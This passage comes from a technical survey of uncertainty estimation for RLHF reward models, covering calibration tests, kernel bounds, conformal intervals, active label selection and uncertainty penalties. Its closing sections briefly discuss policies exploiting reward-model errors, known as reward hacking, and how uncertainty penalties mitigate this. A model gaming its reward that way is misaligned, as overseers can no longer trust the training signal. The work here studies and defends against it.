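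Mehta and colleagues report gains of over 13% relative to the baselines, mostly late in training. They describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run only a few repetitions. No people supplied labels. The labeler and the judge came from the same company, so they may share preferences that human users don't have.

The *Jeopardy!* test ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Neither method improved its win rate significantly. Both methods rarely abstained, but AE-Borda-DPO abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong.

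They also checked dropout directly on 20,560 quiz questions. Log-probabilities varied most across runs for incorrect answers, which they take as a sign that the estimates are "somewhat meaningful". But part of this pattern could arise even if the variation doesn't reflect what the model doesn't know. If dropout changes the odds of every token by the same small factor, the log-probability of a token at 50% moves 50 times as much as that of a token at 99%, so unlikely answers would look uncertain just because they are unlikely.

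### Ridge and logistic regression on frozen features

A team can keep more of the theory by freezing the language model and learning only a final weighted sum of its features. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this a Bayesian linear head. Let φ_i be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i. The uncertainty of an answer with features z is

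u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ φ_iφ_iᵀ + λI.

This is σ_n/√λ for a linear dueling kernel. The matrix H has one row per feature instead of one per label, so with 4,096 features it takes up 134 megabytes however many labels there are. The kernel matrix for 100,000 labels takes up 80 gigabytes. Computing explicit uncertainty is therefore feasible at this scale if the features don't change.

The earlier intervals then apply under three assumptions. The true reward must be a weighted sum of the features, to within a known error ε. The norm of the weights must have a known bound. The features must not depend on the noise in the labels, which rules out fine-tuning the network on the same comparisons but allows training it on other data. The linearity assumption is harder to check. It can fail if removing a "not" barely changes the features but greatly changes the true reward, because a weighted sum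 with bounded weights would also barely change.

The width of the credible interval depends on how many directions the feature differences are spread over. Suppose people have judged 100,000 evenly matched pairs, each feature difference φ_i has length 1, and λ = 1. If the differences are spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the 95% credible interval for a new pair's reward difference is ±0.74. With only 100 directions, it is ±0.12. An interval with a frequentist guarantee would be wider.

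*RewardUQ* computes an interval for each answer's reward and combines the two to bound the win probability. If two answers are nearly identical, their features are nearly the same, so u(z − z′) is close to zero, but u(z) + u(z′) may still be large. The sum can also be large because comparisons between answers to one question give no information about features that all those answers share. Using u(z − z′) directly avoids both problems.

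### Wide networks as kernels

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, keep a guarantee while training the whole network. Their proof relies on the fact that the parameters of a very wide network hardly move during training. The output is then almost linear in the parameters, and its gradient at the starting point acts as a fixed set of features. The inner product of two gradients is a kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, so the proof for kernel logistic regression carries over with an added error ε for the approximation. Verma and colleagues write κ for the smallest slope of the link function. If κ is instead one divided by that slope, as in the earlier sections, the interval for a reward difference has half-width

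[B + √(κ/λ) · √(d̃ + 2 log(1/δ)) + 1/√(λκ)] σ_n + 2ε.

The effective dimension d̃ replaces 2γ_n. It counts patterns over every pair of options that was available in any round, including pairs nobody compared, so it is at least twice the information gain of the actual data. The regret bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds T only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. This is a strong condition even for ReLU networks, which the theorem covers. Their kernel is about as rough as a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, and on a sphere in five coordinates its information gain can grow like T^0.8.

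The required width is even more demanding. The error ε is proportional to

m^(−1/6) √(log m) · L³ (n/λ)^(4/3),

where m is the width and L is the number of layers. With three layers, 1,000 comparisons and λ = 1, bringing this expression down to 0.01 takes more than 10^50 units per layer. Verma and colleagues used 50 in their experiments.

The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that the reward function has a bounded norm under the network's kernel, and that this kernel can distinguish all the options. Nearly identical answers come close to violating the last condition and can make the norm very large.

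The experiments used artificial rewards with five coordinates and five options per round. The algorithms had lower regret than methods with linear rewards, as expected, since the true functions (a square and a cosine) are nonlinear. The square function has an average value of about 5.6, well outside the assumed range. The multiplier was 1, but the theorem requires more than 7.5 even for rewards between −1 and 1. The results support using a flexible reward model but don't test the interval.

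### Calibration on real preferences

*RewardUQ*, the most direct test of the dropout method so far, compares it with an ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen features, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify the whole model), and the Bayesian linear head. The base models were generic Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Each method was trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

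The linear head scored best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods with frozen features did well on Skywork models, but on generic models they did worse than dropout and the adapters, which can change the features. This fits the theory, since a linear head can only be as good as its features.

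Calibration looked good at first. For two representative Qwen3 models, predicted win probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. Across all settings, that error was mostly below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

However, the error of the bounds is a weak test of coverage. Comparisons with similar upper bounds are grouped, and a group counts as an error only if its average win frequency exceeds its average bound. Suppose a group has an upper bound of 0.80, and half its pairs have a true win probability of 0.60 and the other half 0.95. The average is 0.775, so the recorded error is zero, even though the bound is too low for half the pairs. A bound that always equals 1 also has zero error. For this reason *RewardUQ* also uses a ranking score that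 rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. *RewardUQ* fixes the multipliers by hand, at 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for dropout and the ensemble of small networks, so the intervals have no proven confidence level to check.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without a kernel or norm bound. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict quantiles of the rating an answer will receive. They then adjust the resulting intervals on a held-out calibration set until they contain enough of the ratings in that set. If new answers are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that the order of the combined data carries no information, the intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings.

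The guarantee applies to numerical ratings, and it covers the next rating rather than the mean. For a preference label, such an interval must usually include both 0 and 1 unless one option wins at least 90% of the time. The finite-sample guarantee also holds only on average over answers, so coverage could be perfect on 90% of them and zero on the other 10%, and training may push a policy toward exactly the answers whose rewards are overestimated. Pan and colleagues prove coverage for almost every individual answer only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the model learns the true quantiles.

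The experiments test whether uncertainty estimates identify unreliable predictions. For each method, the table gives the mean squared error of its predictions on the half of the test answers for which its uncertainty estimates are lowest.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
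| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Dropout reduces the error by 28% to 58% compared with a random half, so it contains useful information, although other methods usually do better. Part of the difference may come from better predictions, because each method also trains its own predictor. The test doesn't measure coverage, since making every interval a tenth as wide wouldn't change the ranking or the scores.

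### Does uncertainty save labels?

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection in DPO. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, tested them on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, and used several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection gave about the same win rates as random selection and took about 20 times as long per round.

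Active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

This result doesn't refute AE-Borda-DPO, which uses a different selection rule. Oh and colleagues chose the questions with the most varied answers, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Varied answers don't imply uncertain rewards, and the second step favours lopsided comparisons, which are less informative under Bradley–Terry. The study does show that random selection is a strong baseline, and that a model's win rate can rise while its benchmark accuracy falls. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90%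 of comparisons but lost more than 10 points of accuracy.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system that trained Gemma models on fewer than 20,000 labels and matched standard training on 200,000. The system represents uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, whose outputs for the same answer vary to reflect what it hasn't yet learned, and uses that uncertainty to choose informative comparisons. It also updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive and adds a small positive amount to each training signal, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold gain in label efficiency. The paper's predicted thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

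### Penalising uncertain rewards

Uncertainty can also protect a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the penalty should be. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one but pays for moving away from it. If the price is the same weight τ that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the reward to use in training is

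−τ log E[e^(−r/τ)],

which for a Gaussian distribution equals μ − σ²/(2τ). The penalty depends on the square of σ, so calibration matters more than in a lower bound of the form μ − βσ. With τ = 0.1 and a true σ of 1, the penalty should be 5. A model that reports half the true σ would apply only 1.25.

Small ensembles estimate σ² poorly. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for K models, which is 71% for five models and 32% for 20. The Gaussian formula can also give far too low a value. If four models give an answer a reward of 2 and a fifth gives it −1, the formula yields −7.6 at τ = 0.1, well below the lowest of the five rewards, while the exact expression yields −0.84.

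Hahami and colleagues review earlier work in which ensemble-based penalties reduced reward hacking, but run no training experiments of their own. That earlier work also found that the members of an ensemble can share mistakes, which no measure of their disagreement can detect. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with standard deviation 1 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.5. The models' spread reflects only the individual part, so a nominal 95% interval of ±0.98 around their average contains the true value only about two thirds of the time, and adding more models hardly changes this.

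Shared errors are most dangerous during policy training, when the model moves towards answers unlike those in the preference data. Neither *RewardUQ* nor Pan and colleagues tested their methods in this setting. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the answers could make their intervals unreliable, and leave recalibration during training to future work.
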